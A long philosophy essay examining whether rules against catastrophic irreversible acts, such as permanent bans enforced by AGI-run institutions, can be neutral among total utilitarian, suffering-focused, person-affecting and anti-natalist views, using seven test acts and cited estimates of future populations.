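# Whether criteria of catastrophic irreversibility can be neutral among moral views

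## What makes an irreversible act catastrophic, and what neutrality would mean

A criterion of catastrophic irreversibility is a rule that identifies acts that nobody can undo and that are bad enough to forbid permanently. Most proposals for such a rule come from attempts to define an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. People with different moral views disagree about which acts the rule should cover because they disagree about how bad human extinction would be, whether humanity should settle other star systems, and whether it is good to create new happy beings. People could accept a neutral criterion without first settling those disputes, or it would at least not be biased against any of their views.

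This mattered little until recently, because no institution could keep a ban in force for very long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change that. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its founding goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim that this is feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it. They are less sure that the AI systems could be kept loyal to the intended goals for that long. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) extends the idea to treaties. Two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by building all their military and police AI to uphold an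 agreement, provided each could verify what the other had built.

Suppose that institutions of this kind made a permanent ban possible. Someone would have to decide what it should forbid, and even with the support of a large majority of the world's powers, it would bind people who had not agreed to it, including those born long after it was adopted. Campaigners and officials already face a mild version of this problem. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that would prevent "universally unacceptable risks". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to name the AI risks that nobody should ever permit. Neither document proposes enforcement for a million years. But "universally" implies that the risks are unacceptable whatever moral view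 one starts from, which is in doubt for some of the largest irreversible acts.

### When nobody can undo an act

A criterion has to cover both permanence and badness. Permanence is harder to define than it seems, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) shows in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm mean something narrower, a large change after which restoring the earlier state is impossible, or extremely difficult, on the timescale that matters. Even this narrower kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, since people can regrow many forests if they pay for it, but no amount of money can bring back those killed by air pollution.

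The phrase "restoring the earlier state" raises a further difficulty, because someone has to choose which features of the earlier state matter. Even human extinction, which seems the clearest case of an irreversible event, depends on this choice. Forethought's essay estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation within the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. Someone who cares that there be a flourishing civilisation might say that this would largely undo the extinction, while someone who cares about human beings in particular would say that it would not. So values enter the criterion before anyone has asked how bad the act is.

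Some conditions also last even though somebody could end them. The rulers of an unshakeable dictatorship, for example, could always relent. Such cases affect how to define lock-in, the usual term for an event that fixes some important feature of the long-term future. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the word "impossible" because using it would require specifying who has which options, which is hard when a regime has created beings designed to dislike change. They instead define lock-in by probability. A feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. This definition covers a dictatorship whose rulers could relent but almost certainly never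 will.

Forethought's essay calls it the best definition available, but adds that it sets no sharp boundary because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". For acts that affect a whole civilisation, a workable notion of irreversibility combines the two ideas by counting an act as irreversible if nobody can restore what came before without unbearable sacrifice, or if anyone who could do so is very unlikely to.

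### When the act is also very bad

To be catastrophic, an irreversible change must be for the worse, and it must be large. Sunstein gives the examples of losing a wisdom tooth and losing a very small forest with no wildlife, which are both irreversible but don't call for special precautions. American courts apply a similar test when they decide whether to halt a project before trial. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must also be serious. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is looser. It refers to "serious or irreversible damage", which, read literally, would include the loss of the very small forest.

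To judge that a change is for the worse, one needs a baseline to compare the result with and a view about what makes one outcome better than another. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of competing definitions, Greaves (2023) explains why it is controversial whether early human extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. The answer depends partly on how one values lives that have not yet begun and partly on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Three families of moral views disagree on these points.

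Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. The introductory article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both total 1,000, so the two worlds are equally good. On this view, adding a new happy person improves the world, just as making an existing person happier does.

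A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) distinguishes strong negative utilitarianism, on which only minimising suffering or other ill-being counts, from weak forms, on which happiness also counts but reducing suffering generally comes first. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most people who hold suffering-focused views are pluralists who think other things matter too.

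On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Many who hold such a view add that we cannot compare a person's existing with their never existing, so creating a happy person does not make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

Applied evenly, that reasoning would make it neutral to create a person whose life is nothing but misery, which few people can accept. This motivates the asymmetry, the claim that it is wrong to create a miserable life but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014) notes that many philosophers who deny that an extra happy life makes the world better still think that an extra miserable life makes it worse. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*,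 mentions one defense of the asymmetry, which ties wrongness to complaints: a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created her, but a happy person who was never created does not exist to complain.

### Kinds of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued about neutrality for decades in a different setting, where the question is whether a liberal state may favour some ways of life over others. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, sorts the answers by the stage of policy-making they apply to. A policy has neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason involves no judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. It has neutrality of effect if, relative to some baseline, it leaves no conception more or less successful than its rivals, or if other policies compensate for any difference. Patten himself proposes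 neutrality of treatment, which requires the state's policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally, however well each then fares.

His example is a public field where a local authority used to forbid team sports but now lets any group sign up to play the sport of its choice. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket. If the authority's reason is that people need exercise, the policy is neutral in justification. It is also neutral in treatment, because both groups get the same right to book the field. But its effects are unequal, because softball is now easy to play while the cricketers still cannot find enough people for a game. If the authority instead opened the field only to softball because more people would use it, the policy would still be neutral in justification, since the reason involves no judgement that softball is the better sport. But hardly anyone would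 call that policy even-handed.

Patten makes the same complaint on a larger scale. He thinks neutrality of justification permits too much, since it would allow an official church set up to strengthen the state's authority rather than because anyone in power thinks its doctrine true. Neutrality of effect would rule out almost every policy, since almost all of them help some ways of life more than others, and even the basic liberties make life harder for unpopular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a possible repair for neutrality of justification, under which the state must not appeal to conceptions of the good that are open to reasonable disagreement, and must not pursue a neutral end by favouring one permissible conception over another.

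These ideas also apply to a permanent prohibition, though less neatly. Suppose creating digital minds were banned because their makers might lose control of them. The ban would be neutral in justification, since people of any moral view can worry about losing control. Its effect would be unequal, because it would defeat the plans of anyone who hoped to fill the future with happy digital minds but would not affect the plans of people who never saw value in that. It is harder to say whether the ban would treat the two groups equally. Softball and cricket players can be given equal rights to book the field, but there is no obvious unit for dividing the long-term future between people who want it full of life and people who would rather leave most of it empty. The players can also use the field on different days, whereas rival views about how much life there should be concern the same universe.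 Little earlier work helps here. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, found almost no political philosophy that engaged explicitly with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

Patten derives neutrality from a value that is not itself neutral, a fair opportunity for each person to live by his or her own conception of the good. His principle therefore requires no neutrality toward people whose conception would deny others that opportunity, and someone who wanted to kill everybody could hardly demand equal accommodation under it. He also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. Ordinary governments can redo that weighing whenever circumstances change, but whoever writes a permanent ban would have to get it right the first time. Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good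 ways of life even where citizens disagree about them, reject the principle in all its common formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one of their objections is that neutralists value agreement too highly.

People may agree that an act should be prohibited while disagreeing about how bad it is. A ban needs only agreement on what to prohibit, and people might reach it for quite different moral reasons. Philosophers call this an overlapping consensus. Greaves expects, for instance, that even those who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad will count some other events as existential catastrophes.

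People will disagree about degree again, though, when guarding against one listed act makes another more likely. Surveillance strict enough to stop anyone from building a weapon that could kill everybody would also be useful to a tyrant. Sunstein finds the same pattern in environmental policy, where cutting fossil fuels may mean more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. On his account, the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side. A permanent ban is also an irreversible act, so it should be weighed in the same way.

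### Seven test acts

Applying each proposed criterion to the same seven acts, listed below, makes the criteria easier to compare. The result of each act is certain and nobody will ever reverse it, so any disagreement about an act is about values rather than how likely the result is.

1. Killing everyone. Someone kills every human being, and no other intelligent life ever arises on Earth.
2. Everyone freely choosing to have no children. Nobody coerces anybody, the last generation lives out its natural span, and humanity ends.
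3. A permanent world tyranny in which most people live badly.
4. Unlimited settlement of space by a mostly happy society in which a small share of people suffer severely.
5. Creating vast numbers of happy digital minds, that is, minds that run on computers and can feel.
6. Creating vast numbers of suffering digital minds.
7. A permanent ban on leaving the solar system, under which people on Earth go on living much as they do now.

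Several of these cases are most useful in pairs. Killing everyone and universal childlessness both leave a world without people, so a criterion based only on the final state cannot distinguish them, but one based on consent or victims can. The happy and the suffering digital minds differ only in the sign of their welfare, so they directly test the asymmetry. Space settlement and the ban on leaving the solar system conflict, since the surest way to forbid unlimited settlement permanently would be to impose something close to that ban.

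The "small share" in the fourth act could be a very large number of people. Barrett and Schmidt cite estimates of the expected number of future people that start at a billion billion (10^18) if we allow some chance of space settlement or digital life. If one in a million of them suffered severely, that would be a trillion people, more than a hundred times the Earth's present population.

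## What total utilitarians count as catastrophic

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, because the smaller war would kill billions and the larger one would kill only the remaining 1 per cent as well. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilisation, which has lasted only a few thousand years so far, on a planet that should stay habitable for about another billion. Killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent all their descendants from ever living.

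Total utilitarians add up welfare, so for them extinction is as bad as the future would have been good. Parfit pointed out that people who care about science, art or moral progress could agree with him about extinction for their own reasons. But total utilitarians can't judge how bad extinction would be without estimating how many people would otherwise have lived.

### How many lives are at stake

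In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live at once in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, the total would be 10^23. With minds run on computers, it would be 10^38, assuming that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Bostrom used these estimates to work out how much would be lost by delaying space settlement, but he concluded that utilitarians should care more about whether settlement ever happens.

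In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many lives the future could contain. If Earth supported a population of one billion for one billion years, there would be 10^16 lives of about a century each. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, there could be at least 10^32 such lives. With minds run on computers, there could be at least 10^52.

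These figures aren't equally reliable. The lowest depends only on a smaller population than today's surviving for a very long time. The middle one requires interstellar travel. The highest also requires that a computation can have experiences, and if it can't, those 10^52 lives have no value to a utilitarian. Bostrom replies that even if the highest figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would have a higher expected value than saving a billion lives.

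### Why a ban on settling space is a catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Three depend on the idea of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as anyone could achieve.

- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
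- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is irremediably bad. An example is a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The permanent ban on leaving the solar system is a case of stagnation and kills nobody. But a total utilitarian can repeat Parfit's comparison using extinction, the ban and the settlement of space as the three outcomes. On Bostrom's figures for biological humans, these contain zero, 10^16 and 10^32 future lives. The difference between extinction and the ban is tiny compared with the difference between the ban and settlement, so for a total utilitarian the ban is almost as bad as killing everyone. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) define existential catastrophe by the loss of future population and note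 that an event that stopped humanity from ever settling the stars could qualify, even if people survived on Earth for a very long time.

A total utilitarian who accepts these estimates would see a permanent ban on settling beyond the solar system as giving up nearly all the value the future could hold, even though such a ban might look like a cautious compromise.

### The other test acts

For a total utilitarian, universal childlessness is almost as bad as killing everyone. Either would prevent 10^18 years of future life, on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. Killing everyone today would also take perhaps 40 years from each person, or about 3 × 10^11 years in total, which adds less than a millionth to the loss. The last generation's free consent to childlessness doesn't change the sum. A rule against this outcome might have to compel some people to have children. A total utilitarian would count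 the resulting unhappiness, but it would be small compared with the loss of 10^16 lives.

Large enough benefits to people now alive could, in principle, make up for extinction. Michael Da Silva argues that extinction is therefore not necessarily bad on most plausible consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes. But on the Earth-only estimate, each of the roughly eight billion people alive would have to gain the equivalent of more than a million good lifetimes. The argument therefore matters in practice only to someone who expects a much shorter or poorer future.

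Total utilitarians think it is very good to create vast numbers of happy digital minds, and equally bad to create as many suffering ones if their welfare is equally far below zero. They also think it is very good for a mostly happy society to settle space without limit. If one person in a million in that society suffers severely, they weigh that life against the 999,999 others. They still count the settlement as very good unless some suffering is so bad that this many mostly happy lives cannot outweigh it.

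A permanent world tyranny is harder to classify. If most of its subjects have lives worse than no life at all, it is worse than extinction, and it gets worse as it grows. But people can live badly by present standards and still have lives slightly worth living. A tyranny over 10^32 such people, each at welfare level 1, has 10^14 times the total welfare of 10^16 people flourishing on Earth at level 100, so a total utilitarian would have to prefer the tyranny. This is an instance of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up entirely of lives barely worth living.

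Critical-level utilitarians avoid that conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up, so an extra person improves the world only if her welfare is above that level. If they set the level just above the average welfare in the spacefaring society, settling space would make the world worse, and the damage would grow with every new colony.

### Successors who are not human

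The test act is killing everyone, on the assumption that no other intelligent life ever arises on Earth. Without that assumption, a total utilitarian could reach the opposite verdict. If digital minds replaced humans and were at least as numerous and as happy, a total utilitarian would think little had been lost. If they were happier, the gain could outweigh even the killing of everyone alive. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction if that would free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives.

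Others want the future to remain recognisably human. Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, somewhat as a natural wonder is. Replacing humans with happier beings would destroy that value, whatever the effect on total welfare. In *A good exit*, Handfield traces the strongest reasons for prolonging *Homo sapiens* to the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He calls these reasons partial because they depend on who those people are and what they care about. He expects the impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening the species' end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict.

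Total utilitarians give reasons of partiality no independent weight, so the argument implies that most of them should favor the successors. They still have a strong reason for caution, because nobody knows how to check whether a digital mind feels anything. If the successors were unconscious, replacing humans with them would amount to extinction. A total utilitarian would therefore have reason to support a ban on ending the human species only while that doubt lasted, but Frick would have grounds to keep it permanently.

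### When extra lives add less

The verdict on settling space relies on the assumption that ten times as many happy lives are ten times as good. Variable-value views, which Tarsney and Thomas describe as lying between totalism and averaging, drop that assumption. In the simplest version, the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that the function is n/(n + 10^12), where n is the number of people who ever live. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, so extinction now would leave humanity at roughly 9 per cent of the ceiling. A billion years on Earth would bring it to 99.99 per cent. With average welfare fixed, killing everyone now would still be a catastrophe, but the ban on leaving the solar system would lose almost no value.

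Even if value has a ceiling, a good future may still be hard to reach. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. A civilisation that achieved 80 per cent on each of ten factors would reach only about 11 per cent of the best possible value. The essay concludes that most plausible views, with or without a ceiling, are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. Someone who held such a view would have to class many futures as existential catastrophes, even though most people would be glad to live in them.

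The effect of a ceiling also depends on whose lives count towards it, and the same issue arises for average utilitarianism, the view that a world is better the higher its average welfare. If only present and future people counted, an average utilitarian should care much less about extinction. For example, if everyone alive has welfare 1, adding any number of people at level 1.5 cannot raise the average above 1.5, whereas doubling the welfare of those already alive raises it to 2. But the average also includes everyone who has already lived, including animals. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the past 500 million years. With a background population this large, even a great improvement in the lives of the present generation barely changes the average, while a vast future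 population can change it a good deal. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism and variable-value views converge with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

Their worked example has 10^10 people now alive at welfare 1, 10^17 possible future people at welfare 2, a background population at welfare 0, and an even chance of catastrophe. They ask how much average welfare the present generation should give up per unit reduction in the probability of catastrophe. With no background population, the average utilitarian's answer is about 2. It rises to about 4,000 with a background population of 10^13, their estimate for past mammals after giving each one less weight for its short life and small brain. With a background population of 10^20, it is about 20 million, which matches the critical-level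 view. At that rate, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth 2 per cent of the present generation's welfare.

Given the same numbers, an average utilitarian would consider the ban on leaving the solar system bad. With a background population of 10^20, the 10^17 people who could live on Earth would raise the all-time average from almost zero to about 0.002. Bostrom's 10^32 people, at the same level of welfare, would raise it to almost 2.

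An average utilitarian could resist this conclusion by ignoring everyone outside the part of the universe that our choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and can make two people with identical values work against each other. The bigger uncertainty is whether future people would be better off than the average among those our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas say that "all bets are off" if the universe already holds many civilisations happier than ours will ever be. An average utilitarian should then regard human expansion as a loss.

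### A total utilitarian who dislikes risk

Whether killing everyone is a catastrophe also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody knows that, so Bostrom weights each possible future by its probability. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022; published in *The Monist* in 2024) grants the total utilitarian's account of which outcomes are best but rejects the claim that we must maximise expected value. He imagines a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She could reasonably prefer a reserve where she is sure to see 49 species to one with an even chance of 100 or none, although the second has the higher expected total.

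Pettigrew models her caution with Lara Buchak's theory. In ordinary expected utility, an outcome's weight is its probability, which equals the chance of doing at least that well minus the chance of doing better. Buchak applies a function R to both chances before subtracting. If R(x) = x^k and k is above 1, the worst outcomes get more weight than their probability and the best get less. Someone with k = 1.5 would take 4 birds for certain over a 10 per cent chance of 100.

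Pettigrew then considers four futures. His unit of goodness is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The table gives his assumptions and the weights that follow from k = 1.5.

| Future | Goodness | Probability (per 10 million) | Weight at k = 1.5 (per 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 9.9 million | about 9.85 million |
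| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 100,000 | about 150,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 | 1.5 |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other futures in proportion. The donor can instead give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and has the opposite effect. The Happy Future Fund is better by expected utility, since it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years. At k = 1.5 the ranking reverses. The long happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the added chance of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness.

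Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk themselves. He thinks that someone whose choice could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. In his example, a climber is leading a roped party of eight and cannot consult the others. Five would continue and three would turn back, and he thinks she should turn back. He does not endorse hastening extinction, and he expects many readers to reject the longtermist's theory of value or consequentialism instead. He remains agnostic.

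Critics have mostly attacked this extension. Andreas Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that nobody knows a suitable way to combine people's risk attitudes when the choice also determines who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that our actions can change future people's attitudes, which undermines the case for deferring to those attitudes. Neither objection helps a total utilitarian who is personally averse to risk. Pettigrew, replying to Mogensen in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), maintains that rationality permits everything from extreme caution to a strong appetite for risk. If so, two total utilitarians could agree on every probability and value and still disagree about whether to prevent extinction.

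Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the most important reply. They accept the risk aversion but argue that it may be better to reduce the dangers of the future directly than to avoid them by ending humanity. Pettigrew's numbers support this. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000, and reduces the chance of the happy one by the same proportion. A project that reduced the chance of the miserable future by as much, without making the happy one less likely, would do better even by the cautious standard. At k = 1.5, the case for extinction also fails if the miserable future is less than about two-fifths as likely as Pettigrew assumes, and nobody can estimate a one-in-ten-million chance that precisely. With greater risk aversion, the case holds at lower probabilities. A very cautious total utilitarian would therefore want a permanent prohibition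 to cover tyranny and the mass creation of suffering minds first, and would support a ban on extinction only if those protections were likely to hold.

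## What suffering-focused views count as catastrophic

People with suffering-focused views would also want a permanent prohibition to cover tyranny and the mass creation of suffering minds first, even if they aren't averse to risk. They disagree about how much more suffering counts than happiness. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they think the right act is the one that leads to the least total suffering. People with a lexical view think some suffering is so extreme that no amount of happiness can make up for it. People with a weighted view think happiness can make up for any suffering, but that it takes more happiness to do so than total utilitarians think.

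### Why suffering might count for more

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, compares giving a joy-inducing drug to someone who is already untroubled with giving an anaesthetic to a surgery patient. Even if the drug has no drawbacks, giving the anaesthetic seems much more important. A total utilitarian could reply that few people have ever felt a joy as intense as the pain of surgery, so we may be underrating such joy. But anyone who still shares the intuition after allowing for that has a reason to accept at least a weighted view.

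The case for the strict view relies on the bolder claim that nothing is positively good for anyone. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. After a major accomplishment he mainly feels relief. Following the writer Lukas Gloor, he suggests calling bad experiences "problematic", since the opposite is merely "unproblematic". Many people would say their own experience is different. Knutsson thinks the dispute is partly about how to label experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone can say to settle it.

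In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical view from two premises that many people would accept. The first is that ten billion long lives of pure agony are worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. The second is that enough lives not worth living can outweigh any number of happy lives, however happy. He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking.

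1. Suppose one life of agony were no worse than some number k of the slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than 2k, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times k. That contradicts the first premise, so a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
2. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs any happy population we care to name.
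3. One life of agony is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy population too.

Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it appears to make extinction desirable. Denying that all populations are comparable helps little, because it still leaves a weaker result, that perhaps ten billion lives of agony, rather than one, outweigh any amount of happiness. Ten billion is only a billionth of a billionth of the 10^28 expected future people in an estimate he cites.

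Rejecting one of the premises is more promising. Total utilitarians already reject the first, since they think enough slightly bad lives would be worse than the ten billion lives of agony. Someone could instead reject the second by holding that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs lives with enough of what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning.

Some defenders of lexical views appeal to intuitions about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. A few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with them because using the child in this way is wrong, which doesn't show that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. When he imagines the child in a distant country, suffering for unrelated reasons, he no longer feels that the city's happiness should be given up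 to save her.

### Gustafsson's objections

Critics of negative utilitarianism often use examples that count just as much against ordinary utilitarianism. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, looks for one that doesn't. His main example compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person endures a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a strict negative utilitarian has to choose the torture.

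Vinding points out in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that many lexical views avoid the problem, because they count the torture as worse than any number of pinpricks. He also argues that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem, since they would allow one person to be tortured for a century if it gave enough other people a few tiny pleasures.

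The analogy between the two cases seems imperfect. In Vinding's, the other people at least gain something by ordinary standards, whereas in Gustafsson's, nearly everybody would say that the torture outcome is worse for every person. To deny that, a strict negative utilitarian has to say that a century of bliss is no better for anyone than a century of feeling nothing. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would say something close to this. So the objection fails against the strict view only if Knutsson is right about happiness.

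Gustafsson has a different example for lexical views, which compares two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. The lexical view favours the century of pain. Vinding offers two replies. One accepts a sharp threshold and describes whatever lies below it as mere discomfort. The other denies that the boundary is sharp. But in a series of pains, each barely milder than the last, a lexical view still implies that at some step no number of the milder pains is clearly worse than one of the slightly more severe pains just before it. Anyone writing a prohibition based on extreme suffering would have to decide roughly where that step is.

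### Risks of astronomical suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The amount must be significant relative to the future suffering we expect and can influence. Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (2017), also from the Center, instead uses a fixed comparison, requiring severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann's 2022 definition is nearly the same as Daniel's.

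The choice of baseline can matter. For someone who expects a dreadful future, an event causing a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's whole history might be too small to count under the 2016 definition, though it would count under the later ones. None of these definitions requires the suffering to last.

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering from natural processes. Daniel's talk concentrates on side effects. For example, people might create huge numbers of digital minds that cannot communicate, and never notice that those minds are suffering. An AI system whose goals have nothing to do with suffering might run simulations that contain it. People already cause suffering on a very large scale through wars and factory farming, without wanting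 it for its own sake.

An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Daniel's talk describes a hypothetical universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity has achieved its full potential. On that view, no existential catastrophe has happened by the usual definition, because no potential for a desirable future has been lost. The 2016 article gives a more lopsided example of an s-risk, in which an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

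### When settling space turns from good to bad

We can calculate how much extra weight suffering needs before a mixed future becomes bad overall. Let f be the share of a settled population that suffers and w the weight given to suffering, and assume that suffering lives are as intense as happy ones. If each happy life counts as 1 and each suffering life as −w, the average value per life is (1 − f) − wf, which is negative when w is greater than (1 − f)/f.

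| Share of people who suffer | Weight above which settlement is bad |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 3 |
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 1 per cent | 99 |
| one in a million | 999,999 |

In Daniel's example, anyone who gives suffering more than three times the weight of happiness would think it better if that universe were empty.

Population size doesn't affect the threshold, but it multiplies how good or bad the future is on either side of it. Suppose that 1 per cent of Bostrom's 10^32 future people suffer. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 98 values this future at the equivalent of 10^30 happy lives, while someone who gives it a weight of 100 values it at minus 10^30. Their moral views are nearly the same, yet the first thinks that preventing settlement would be an enormous catastrophe and the second thinks it would be an enormous good. No further evidence about the future could settle their disagreement,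 because they already agree about how many people will live, how many of them will suffer and how badly.

On the lexical view, settlement is bad if even one life falls below the line, and on the strict view it is bad if it adds any suffering.

People also disagree about how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists expect a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor agree that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering when equal intensities get equal weight, though they note that most of this happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios. But they think nobody has enough evidence for such an extreme ratio, especially given how people have used technology on farm animals. Someone who gives suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness would welcome settlement if the ratio were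 a million to one, and oppose it if the ratio were a hundred to one. If suffering lives were ten times as intense as happy ones, the threshold weight at f = 1 per cent would fall from 99 to 9.9.

Knutsson also objects that adding up happiness and suffering in this way ignores who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025), he imagines driving a little faster than is safe, which puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk. This seems justified to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not just to make someone's pleasure more intense. He thinks settling space is like the second case, because the people in a terrible future would mostly be different people from those who would have lived in a good one, and they never agreed to the risk. He therefore thinks efforts to prevent extinction should generally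 be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe large-scale suffering.

### Anti-natalism

Knutsson's reasoning about consent seems to count against having any children, since no child agrees to be born and every child might suffer terribly. Anti-natalists accept something like that conclusion. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, define anti-natalism as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, argues that if human existence is bad for humans overall because of some evil it causes, we have a collective duty to stop having children, provided that stopping does not create more of the same evil. Stopping might do so if, for instance, the last generation grew old in misery with nobody to look after them.

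Rex Lee argued in 2025 that anti-natalism is the best justification for longtermism. He starts from Seana Shiffrin's argument that having a child is morally problematic because the child will suffer harms that it never consented to and that the benefits of life cannot justify. Lee concludes that future people are victims of our collective decision to keep having children, so we owe them a better future as restitution. He also thinks the objection to having children would no longer apply if society became so good that the positive side of the average life vastly outweighed the negative. One might instead expect anti-natalists to care little about the distant future. *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?* discusses a version of this challenge, that the strongest practical reasons to protect the environment concern future generations, whom anti-natalists don't want to exist.

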